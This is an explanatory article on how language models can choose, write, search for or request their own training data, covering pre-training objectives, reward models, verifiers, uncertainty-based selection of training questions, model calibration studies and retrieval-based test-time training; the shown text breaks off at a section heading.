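# How language models acquire their own training data after pre-training

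## What does it mean for a language model to acquire its own training data?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, then on smaller sets of examples until it answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks as they intend. People have usually chosen the data for both stages. In recent years, researchers have also built systems in which the model does part of this work by searching for documents, writing practice problems or asking questions of someone who knows more. A training program then updates the model using the results. Researchers mostly study whether this process makes a model more capable and, if so, where the improvement comes from.

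### Next-token prediction and pre-training

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability of each possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training changes.

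Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model works through real documents and predicts each token from the ones before it. In the notation that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, which the model predicts from the $k$ tokens before it, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. If a document reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02, that token contributes log 0.02, or about −3.9, to the sum. If later training raises the probability to 0.5, the contribution rises to about −0.7. For each batch of text, the training program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction each weight would have to move to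 raise the sum, and shifts all the weights slightly that way. Nobody has to label the text, because the document already contains the right answer.

The documents come mostly from the web. Developers start from snapshots such as Common Crawl, strip out menus and boilerplate, delete duplicates, filter for quality and toxicity, and give extra weight to sources they trust, such as Wikipedia and books. These filters have biases, and van Duijn and colleagues note that automated ones can throw out legitimate writing in African American English. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports pre-training its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and four smaller ones on 22 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pre-training data are synthetic, made up of machine-generated solutions, rewrites and dialogues. The team designed the pipelines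 that generated this data, and it chose the overall mixture by predicting how a full-scale model trained on each candidate would score on benchmarks.

Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences, with the dates of Bush's terms.

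### Demonstrations, preferences and verifiers

Post-training is everything done to turn a base model into a usable one. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. When the examples are demonstrations, each pairs an instruction with a good response. The training text is different, but the objective is still next-token prediction.

Demonstrations show one acceptable answer. Preference data show which of two answers is better, which is often easier for a person to say. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the model produces two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a query $x$, and a human annotator picks one. From many such picks developers train a reward model $r$, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

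$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Once the reward model predicts annotators' choices reasonably well, developers use it for reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces attempts and training pushes it towards those that score well.

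In mathematics and programming, a cruder judge, called a verifier, often works better. A verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a program run, a proof checker, a reference answer or another model. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts. In its common form, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The score determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the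 model learns nothing from the problem. The choice of problems therefore strongly affects how much the model learns.

The K2 Team used most of these tools on its largest model. It ran reinforcement learning separately in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention (withholding an answer when appropriate). In each area, the model acted in an environment such as a sandboxed computer or a search engine, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the resulting specialist models into one and used demonstrations to close the remaining gaps.

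Alignment-stage data consists of demonstrations, preference judgements and graded tasks that developers prepare to make a pre-trained model behave as intended. "Alignment" is a loose term, since the data also teaches skills such as algebra. Training on it can take much less compute than pre-training. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made training with verifiers popular, took about 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for pre-training the underlying model. He expects the share of compute used for such training to keep growing.

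### Changing the weights and reading text in context

A model can also use information it did not learn in training. If a user pastes a manual into the prompt, the model can answer questions about it, and if the prompt includes a few worked examples, the model will often follow their pattern. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. The information is in the context, which is the text the model is currently processing, and is lost when the conversation ends unless a program saves it and adds it to a later prompt.

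A weight update applies to every later conversation, takes up no room in the prompt, and can change how the model behaves on questions that look nothing like the training examples. It can also damage abilities the model already had. Much of what people loosely call a model "learning" from the web or from its users is reading in context, which doesn't update the weights and so doesn't count when asking who supplies the training data.

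### Three ways to get data

Self-acquired data are training examples that a model chose, found, wrote or asked for, and that a training program then uses to update the model's weights. These verbs are shorthand and don't imply that the model wants to learn. The model outputs text, and a surrounding program treats some of that text as a search query, an exercise or a question for somebody, acts on it, and stores the result.

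A model that searches for training data looks through text that already exists. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes a system called ALAS, in which the model draws up a curriculum for a subject, retrieves current web pages on it, turns them into question-and-answer pairs and trains on those. It then uses test results to revise the curriculum.

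A model can also write its own training data. Self-Instruct, an early example in the same survey, gave a pre-trained model 175 seed tasks and had it write more instructions and responses like them. After filtering, more than 52,000 instructions remained. Later systems use self-play, in which the model both sets problems and tries to solve them.

One way for a model to acquire data is to ask an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. The answers cost money, and an hour of a chemist's time is expensive compared with the computing a model needs to write its own exercises, so the model has to be selective about what it asks. The closest standard practice is online learning from human feedback, in which developers keep collecting preference judgements during training, though the model isn't asking for anything if the developers choose the prompts.

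Most systems acquire data repeatedly. They look for a gap in what the model can do, get data to fill it, update the weights and test the result. This cycle is the acquisition loop, and one pass through it is a round.

| | Pre-training data | Alignment-stage data | Self-acquired data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Developers, through crawls, filters and mixing rules | Developers, who set the prompts and tasks | The model, through its queries, exercises or questions |
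| Who produces it | People who write on the web, and models that developers prompt | Annotators, stronger models, and the model itself when it attempts a set task | Authors of existing text, the model itself, or an expert |
| Who judges it | Developers' filters and classifiers | Annotators, reward models and verifiers | A verifier, an expert or the model itself |
| When it arrives | Mostly before training begins | Between training stages; attempts at tasks arise during training | Round by round, depending on what the model can do by then |
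| Where its information comes from | The written record of a great many people | Human judgement, reference answers, program runs | Documents, experts and verifiers; failing those, only the model's existing weights |
| What developers see before training | The whole corpus in principle, samples of it in practice | Demonstrations, comparisons and tasks, but not the attempts | The loop's rules and starting material, but not the examples, unless they stop each round to look |

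Synthetic data and self-acquired data are different, though people often confuse them. The 10 trillion machine-generated tokens behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic pre-training data, but they are not self-acquired, because developers decided what the pipelines should generate before the models that learned from the data existed. A web page that a person wrote in 2009 becomes self-acquired data if a model found it through its own search and it was then used for training.

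The last row of the table shows a practical change for developers. The K2 Team has published its pre-training data, so anyone can search it before training on it. The examples for the fifth round of an acquisition loop can't be searched in advance, because they don't exist until the fourth round has changed the model that will choose them.

### Who chose, who produced, who judged?

In borderline cases, whether a training example counts as self-acquired depends mostly on who chose its topic, who produced its text, and who judged it fit to train on. It counts if the model chose the topic, regardless of who did the rest. It also counts if people set the problem but the model both produced and judged the answer, because no one else then helped decide what the model learned to reply. Producing the text alone is not enough. In every case, the model's weights must then be updated on the example.

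That final condition excludes retrieval, because the retrieved pages go into the model's context and don't change its weights. Retrieval would otherwise pass the test easily, since a model that looks something up before answering chooses the query and often judges the results. Zitong Yang makes the same distinction in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), noting that retrieval keeps knowledge outside the model and that the size of the context window limits how much of it the model can use. If a program saved the pages and later trained the model on them, they would become self-acquired data.

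Reinforcement learning on tasks that people set is the hardest case to classify. In one sense the model trains on its own text, because it writes every attempt and its weights change as a result. But developers choose the problems and a verifier judges the attempts, so the model only produces the text, and such data belong to the alignment stage. *K2-Horizon* contains a similar case. Its smaller models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the team took pairs of better and worse continuations from the models' own looping outputs and trained on those. The models wrote the text, but the developers decided that looping was the problem and that training on this text would fix it. The distinction is narrow, though, because many systems on the writing route differ from ordinary reinforcement learning only in that the model also supplies the problems.

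Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Whether the resulting data counts as self-acquired depends on who chooses the questions. Ordinarily, engineers write the prompts, the stronger model answers, and the engineers filter the answers before training the weaker model on them. The weaker model plays no part in acquiring this data. If the weaker model instead picks the questions, perhaps because it keeps failing on them, and sends them to the same teacher, it acquires the data itself, by asking. The text might be identical word for word, though the mix of topics will probably differ.

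Conversations with users fail the test more clearly. Van Duijn and colleagues mention WildChat, a collection of over a million real exchanges between people and ChatGPT that developers can use for fine-tuning. Users brought up the topics, ChatGPT wrote the replies, and whoever trains on the collection decides which exchanges to keep. Even a company that trains a model on that model's own chats is using conversations that its customers steered. A conversation would pass the test if the model used it to find something out, for example by asking a technician how her laboratory calibrates an instrument, and was then trained on her reply. The technician would be an expert in the sense above, even if she didn't know it.

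The test doesn't specify which model's weights change, and that matters when an agent trains a different model. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions, such as running code. Even if the agent chooses, writes and judges an entire dataset, the model trained on it has received its data from outside, as it would from a human engineer. The data are self-acquired only if the agent trains itself or a copy of itself. The work is hard to automate in either case. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that even powerful agents mishandled the format of the training data they prepared, and that they did better when given packaged human expertise.

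### A model that changed its weights without training data

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) falls outside the definition because it tested whether a model could improve itself without any training. The experiment gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its own weights. The software blocked the model from calculating gradients, so any new value had to come from code that the model wrote.

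Each session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice math problems. On each turn after that, the model could either run code on its weights, answer practice problems with and without its latest edit, or read its hidden states, which are the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. It could run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. If the model chose an edit to keep, the software tested it on practice problems that had not been available during the session and reported the result. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

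Five of the first eight sessions under these rules ended with the model withdrawing. The other three each led to an edit, which the researchers tested on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. The unedited model got 57.2% right. The edited versions got 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The best edit changed only one setting, raising the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. According to the model's own explanation, this makes those layers forget earlier text faster.

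That edit seems to have mostly made the model better at finishing its answers, and there is no sign that it learned any new mathematics. The test counted an answer as wrong if the model was still reasoning when it reached 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3.5 27B often was, sometimes repeating one sentence hundreds of times. The edit cut the share of answers that hit the limit from 33.6% to 26.1%, a fall about as large as the gain in accuracy. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions. That is true of the sequence of models in use, but each session was a separate attempt starting from the original weights, so the steady rise is partly due to the order in which the better attempts happened to come. The result seems to depend on model size. In a simpler version of the set-up, the 2-billion-weight model of the same family made no edit, the 4-billion one badly damaged its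 performance in its own tests and then withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

By the definition above, none of this involved self-acquired data, because there were no training examples. But the model still received information from outside. The researchers supplied the practice problems, and a verifier, software that held the reference answers, graded every attempt. Without those grades, the model would have had far less information for telling good edits from bad ones. The experiment removed the dataset but kept the verifier, which is some evidence that the result depended heavily on the verifier.

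### Other definitions of self-improvement

Researchers more often speak of "self-improvement" than of self-acquired data, and they disagree about what the term covers. Yang and colleagues require two properties, autonomy and continuity. An autonomous process runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, but it may use teacher models, verifiers and reward models as long as the loop is automatic once it starts. A continuous process repeats, and each round builds on the results of earlier ones.

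Neither condition is required for data to be self-acquired. A model that asks a radiologist about the scans it finds hardest and trains on her answers has acquired its own data, because it decided what to ask. It fails the survey's autonomy condition because it relies on continuing human annotation. Oddly, the same loop would qualify under the survey's rule if a stronger model replaced the radiologist. A model that gathers data once, trains on them and stops has also acquired its own data, but it fails the continuity condition and so has not improved itself in the survey's sense.

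The survey also sorts the ways of getting data into three kinds. In static curation, the model picks from existing text, which matches the searching route. In synthetic generation, it produces new text, which matches the writing route. In environment interaction, it browses websites, runs code or plays games and keeps a record of what happened. Depending on who set the task, these records may fall under searching, writing or plain alignment-stage data. The survey has no separate category for asking an expert. Its categories also overlap, as with ALAS, which appears under synthetic generation although it begins by searching the web.

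Many of the methods in the survey would fail the test of who chose, produced and judged the data. FineWeb-Edu, for example, is a pre-training corpus whose makers used one model's ratings to train a filter that scores web pages by educational value. Microsoft trained Phi-1 partly on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote to Microsoft's specifications. In both cases, a model did work that people used to do, but a different model learned from the result. Such results are good evidence that machine-made or machine-selected data can be useful, but weaker evidence that a model can usefully select or make data for itself.

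Zitong Yang sets much stricter requirements than the survey does. He defines a continually self-improving system as one that can write new knowledge into its weights without losing old abilities, generate its own training signal and gain from it beyond what existing human data provide, and choose its own learning algorithm. He also rules out stronger teachers when testing whether a model can improve by its own efforts, because copying a more capable model would make improvement trivially easy. One of his experiments used GPT-4 to expand a small set of documents into a large one, so he presents it as a study of efficient learning rather than self-improvement.

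The survey and the thesis disagree about teachers because their definitions track different things. The survey's definition concerns how much human labour a loop still needs, and a teacher model needs none. The thesis's definition concerns the source of the improvement, which can be attributed to the teacher rather than to the model being trained. Who chose the data is a third criterion, and the same system can be classified differently under each.

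### Why interest has grown

The most immediate reason for a model to acquire its own training data is that human data is expensive. People have to read and compare answers to produce preference data, and demonstrations in medicine or advanced mathematics require people with rare skills. Lambert estimates that the data budgets that kept many open research groups from using human feedback were between $100,000 and $1 million. Yang and colleagues write that each further example costs more as a dataset grows, because expert labour is limited.

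High-quality text on the internet may be running short, and Zitong Yang treats its approaching exhaustion as a reason to find out whether a model can learn more from a fixed set of documents than it does by training on them repeatedly. Text can also be scarce in specialised areas. A company's internal records or the literature of a small scientific field may consist of a few documents that state each fact once, whereas pre-training works best on facts that appear in many places and wordings.

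Better models have also made the idea more practical. Preparing data mostly involves searching, programming and judging text, and current models do these tasks well enough for developers to give them parts of the work.

The most ambitious argument is that relying on people for training data may put a ceiling on a model's ability. Yang and colleagues ask how a model could get much better than the people who supply all its demonstrations and judgements. Once it matches its annotators, their feedback may no longer help it improve. The argument is weaker in mathematics and software, where people can grade work they could not have produced, by running a proof checker on a proof or tests on a program. The ceiling is lowest in subjects that have no such check, such as strategy or long-form writing. In those subjects, a model working alone would also have the least evidence of whether its new data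 were any good.

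## How can a model tell what it needs to learn?

Each round of an acquisition loop starts with finding a gap in what the model knows or can do. The program running the loop has to infer these gaps from the model's behaviour, because nobody can read them off its weights. It usually gives the model many questions and looks for those whose answers change between attempts, those the model gets right only some of the time, or those it gets right only when given the relevant document. These signals pick out different questions, and a loop that relies on the wrong one can end up acquiring data that teach the model nothing.

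### Disagreement between answers

The simplest test is to ask the same question several times. Because generation is partly random, a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Entropy measures how widely the answers scatter:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $i$. Eight identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two answers has 1 bit, and eight different answers have 3 bits.

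Answers to open-ended questions are hard to compare because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods for handling this. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before computing entropy. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses and measures how far they contradict one another. Neither method needs an answer key, so both are useful in subjects without a verifier, but they measure consistency, which is only weak evidence of correctness.

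### Success rates

Where a verifier can mark the answers, the program can use the success rate instead. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and it falls to zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. Suppose a model attempts three questions eight times each:

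| Question | Solved | $p(1-p)$ | Answers given | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 8 | 0 | Eight different wrong answers | 3 bits |
| B | 4 of 8 | 0.25 | The right answer four times, one wrong answer four times | 1 bit |
| C | 8 of 8 | 0 | The right answer every time | 0 bits |

Group Relative Policy Optimization provides no training signal from a question when all attempts at it get the same result, so only question B changes the weights, with right attempts scoring +1 and wrong ones −1. For the same reason, some self-play systems reward a model for writing problems it solves about half the time.

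Entropy ranks A first. If the loop has access to a textbook or an expert, A may well be the best choice, because a correct answer from outside could teach the model something its own attempts can't. But if the model had given the same wrong answer to A all eight times, the entropy would have been zero, as it is for C.

Real problem sets contain many questions like A and C. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, attempt 37,970 competition-style maths problems eight times each. The model never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%.

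Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will still fail all eight attempts about one time in six. Some systems use fewer attempts by predicting the success rate from the question, but as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) explains, a predicted rate of one half may not be the true rate. If a model always solves half of the problems in a similar-looking set and never solves the rest, the average success rate is one half, but none of the problems is useful. The method in *DARE* (2026) favours problems of medium difficulty but still draws some hard ones and some easy ones. The easy ones make the model less likely to lose skills it already has.

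### *Into the Unknown*

Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko (2024), in *Into the Unknown*, built an early self-learning loop that used inconsistency between a model's answers to detect what it didn't know. For each question, the model gave a main answer by always taking the most probable token, then ten more by random sampling. A version of SelfCheckGPT scored how far the samples contradicted the main answer, from 0 to 1. The system treated any question scoring 0.5 or more as unknown to the model, looked up the answer and trained the model on it.

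The system also needed questions, and the researchers tried four sources. One took trending topics from Google and had the model write a question about each. Another had the model propose topics and write a question it predicted it couldn't answer. A third had it write six questions on its own topics, using what, who, why, where, when and how. The last picked random points in a map of topics and had the model write a question about nearby topics.

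Asking the model for questions it couldn't answer worked poorly. With Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, only 8% of these questions scored as unknown, compared with 36% of the questions it wrote on random topics. Random topics also worked better for five of the other six models.

For the main training experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 3,000 questions on random topics, and 930 of them scored as unknown. The researchers removed duplicates, had GPT-4o, a stronger model, answer the remaining 922, and checked its answers by hand. GPT-4o also judged that Mistral's original answers to 283 of these questions were close to correct, so nearly a third of the questions scored as unknown didn't reflect gaps in Mistral's knowledge.

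After training on the flagged questions, the model's average inconsistency score on them fell from 0.73 to 0.30, but the share of answers judged correct rose only from 19% to 30%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Phi-3-mini, inconsistency fell from 0.73 to 0.38 and correctness stayed at 39%. Because both models had become much more consistent without becoming much more correct, another round of the loop would probably have classified many of the remaining wrong answers as already learned.

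### Failing alone and succeeding with evidence

An inconsistency score also can't show whether a question has a definite answer that the model could learn. In *Iris* (2026), a report on two models that answer hard questions by searching the web, the AllSpark Team describes a filter that checks for this. A language model condenses a group of linked web pages into a graph of entities and their relations, and writes a question that takes several steps through the graph to answer. It then replaces names with descriptions, so that a search for a name won't give the answer away. A reference model attempts each question from memory, and again with the graph in its context. The question stays only if

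$$M(q) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad M(q \mid G) = y$$

where $M$ is the reference model, $q$ the question, $y$ the correct answer and $G$ the graph.

The condition on the left discards questions that the model can already answer from memory. The one on the right discards questions whose stated answer is wrong or isn't the only possible one. The remaining questions should be those where the model lacks information that exists and that it can use. The test is imperfect because the answer is one of the entities in the graph, so the reference model could sometimes pick it out without following the intended reasoning.

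The filter tests a fixed reference model, so its results don't reflect the progress of the models in training. The AllSpark Team uses success rates to track that progress. After each stretch of reinforcement learning, the team selects the questions that the current model solved at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. It then fine-tunes the model on its shortest successful attempt at each question, leaving out attempts that used too few searches. As the model improves, the questions it has mastered drop out and harder ones replace them. The larger *Iris* model scored 88.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, but that score reflects the whole recipe, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

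### Does choosing beat random sampling?

Training on selected data often works better than training on the same amount of randomly chosen data, but the gain is usually modest. Simple selection rules provide much of it. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, tested this with a small student model and a stronger teacher. In each round, a selection rule picked 1,000 examples from a starting set. The teacher wrote a new question modelled on each example, with a worked answer, and the researchers retrained the student from scratch on all the new data generated so far. They used four reasoning tasks, each with a different student of seven or eight billion weights, and ran each experiment three times.

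The baseline picked examples at random. This is equivalent to generating the whole dataset in advance, because the student has no influence on it. The simplest alternative picked the examples where the student was least certain of its own answer, as measured by the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_n$ are the tokens of the student's answer. The loss is high when the student assigned low probabilities to these tokens.

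| Selection rule | What it picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student's loss | Answers the student was least certain of | Best overall |
| Reward model | Answers that a separate model scored lowest | Good on some tasks, worse than random on Game of 24 |
| Teacher as judge | Answers that the teacher graded poorly | Fairly good, but used far more of the teacher's time |
| Lion | Equal numbers of easy and hard examples, by the teacher's grades | Little better than random |
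| BADGE | Examples that are both uncertain and varied | Little better than random |
| Wrong answers | Questions the student got wrong, which requires an answer key | About as good as the best rules on three tasks, far worse than random on GSM8K |

Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best rule on each task. The reward model failed on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, because it gave higher scores to certain answers for their length. Kessler and colleagues also found that selection gives only loose control over what the teacher produces. The difficulty of a single example poorly predicted the difficulty of the teacher's new version, although selecting harder batches did lead the teacher to produce harder batches.

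Koyluoglu compared selecting problems with sampling them at random in reinforcement learning, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method because a badly tuned baseline can make the other method look better than it is. The selection method sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the model got right before training. During training, it keeps estimating which bins give the most mixed results and draws mostly from those. Accuracy on held-out problems started at 37.5% and rose to 41.6% with the best random-sampling setting and 42.9% with the best selection setting. Across ten ways of dividing up each training step, selection was more accurate in seven and less accurate in three. In a separate comparison of methods, dropping only the problems that the model always or never solved before training gave about half of the full method's gain. The gain came from solving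 problems more reliably, as the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was no higher than with random sampling.

Training on selected examples can also work less well than training on random ones, especially when the selection takes the hardest examples from a fixed dataset. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two models on multiple-choice questions, chosen either at random or by one of five measures of difficulty, and random selection was often the best. They attribute this to coverage, or how well the chosen examples represent the whole dataset. They grouped similar examples into clusters and found that accuracy tended to be lower the more a selection's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

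Pandia and colleagues then tried picking one example from each cluster. Using 5% of Tülu 3, a collection that spans many subjects, this method scored 62.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 61.2% for a random 5% and 62.2% for the full set. On a programming test, however, it scored 31.8%, compared with 36.5% for the random 5%. *PPL-Factory* (2026) also reports poor results from picking the hardest examples. On a maths test, training on the 10% of examples that a language model found least predictable gave 59.7%, compared with 65.7% for a random 10%. Another selection method, Data Whisperer, reached 72.5%.

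Kessler and colleagues did best with hard examples, which seems to conflict with these results. The teacher may explain the difference. Kessler and colleagues used a hard example only as the pattern for a new question with a clean worked answer, whereas Pandia and colleagues trained directly on the hard examples, including any errors or oddities in them. The right choice also depends on the model. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *CircuitLens* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights gained from unfamiliar problems, while one with 1.5 billion did better with familiar ones. When the pool contained only olympiad problems, selection made no detectable difference.

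### Confident errors

Measuring how much a model's answers disagree can't distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that gives the same wrong answer every time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that post-training makes such errors much more common. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and counted the wrong answers with an average probability per token of at least 0.95. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many. The chat format accounts for some of the increase, but when three of the model pairs were tested without it, the tuned versions still gave 4 to 14 times as many.

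For each confident error, the researchers then sampled ten more answers to the same question. In 68.4% of cases, the tuned models repeated the same invented answer. Huang and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones.

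This complicates acquisition loops, which need models that can follow instructions. In tests by Ferdinan and colleagues, the base version of Mistral couldn't write a concise question. The models best able to run such a loop may therefore be those whose disagreement is least informative.

More data doesn't always fix a confident error, either. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions where the model had the relevant knowledge, and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty.

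### Questions that stay uncertain

Some questions stay uncertain however much a model learns. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, and call the kind that more knowledge would remove epistemic. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training can improve on a 50% forecast. The entropy of a coin flip stays at 1 bit and $p(1-p)$ stays at its maximum, so a program that selects questions with high values of either would keep choosing coin flips.

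In text, aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous questions and labels that annotators disagree on. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate completely. Guessing causes a similar problem, because a model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so its right-or-wrong outcomes have a variance of about 0.19 even if it understands nothing about the question.

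One remedy is to track learning progress, or how fast a model's success rate on a type of question is changing. A model makes no progress at predicting coin flips, so a program using this signal would soon drop them. The filter in *Iris* also helps, because a question with several valid answers will often fail the test even when the model has the evidence.

### How well models predict their own success

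Another approach, which takes less compute, is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed before it tries. This works well only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for such forecasts on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved. In a second experiment, models could accept or refuse tasks, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. After seeing their results, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned more, but every model remained overconfident.

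*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much stronger model. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model gave the other 87 an average chance of 61.7% but settled only nine (10.3%). Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes.

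Other tests from 2026 also found that models are unreliable judges of what they know. *MIRROR* (2026) covers 16 models from 8 laboratories and reports partial self-knowledge along with systematic overconfidence, which persisted in larger models. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), stated confidence didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones across model families. The same tests suggest another way to find gaps, which is to check separately whether the model knows each fact a question depends on. When GPT-5.2 knew both of the relevant facts, it chose the wrong answer about 6% of the time. When it knew only one, it was wrong 37% of the time.

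*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate because training and grading reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

Overconfidence matters less for choosing data than for most other uses. A program that selects the 1,000 questions with the lowest forecast chance of a correct answer needs only the ranking to be right. It needs accurate probabilities to decide whether a gap has closed or whether to pay an expert to answer a question.

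## Can a model find useful training data by searching?

The most direct way for an acquisition loop to fill a gap it has found is to search for existing text or exercises that cover it. This has worked in several experiments, most clearly when the search starts from a specific question or task. There is weaker evidence that a model should train on what it finds rather than read it in its prompt.

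### Training on the nearest passages

Test-time training updates a model's weights for one question or task at the moment it arrives. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, showed how to do this with retrieved text. Their system handles each test text in five steps:

1. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that lie close together.
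2. A search program compares this vector with those of 210 million sequences from the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, and fetches the 50 nearest.
3. A training program updates the language model on each passage in turn, nearest first, with one gradient step per passage. Long passages take several steps.
4. The updated model predicts the test text.
5. The program restores the original weights before the next test text arrives.

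The training objective is next-token prediction, as in pre-training. Starting with the farthest passages gave much worse results.

Hardt and Sun measured success in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

Here $B$ is the length of the test text in bytes and $u_i$ is its token at position $i$. A lower score means that the model predicted the text better. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 774 million weights:

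| Method | Whole Pile | GitHub code | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.07 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
| Nearest passages placed in the prompt | 1.06 | 1.88 | 0.92 |
| Token frequencies from the passages mixed into the predictions | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Training on the first half of the test text itself | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Training on the nearest passages | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The prompt method was at a disadvantage because GPT-2's context holds only about a thousand tokens, so most of the passages didn't fit, and because the model hadn't been trained to use retrieved text. The system also searched with the whole test text, including the part the model then had to predict. But when Hardt and Sun searched with the first half and tested on the second, the results rarely changed by more than 2%.

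Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with 20 passages per test text. A small GPT-2 improved much more on code, where its bits per byte fell to 51% of the original figure, than on Wikipedia, where they fell to 93%. GPT-Neo, which was pre-trained on the Pile, also improved on code but got 13% worse on European Parliament proceedings and 1% worse on maths. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model kinds of text that it missed in pre-training.

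### Redundant passages and SIFT

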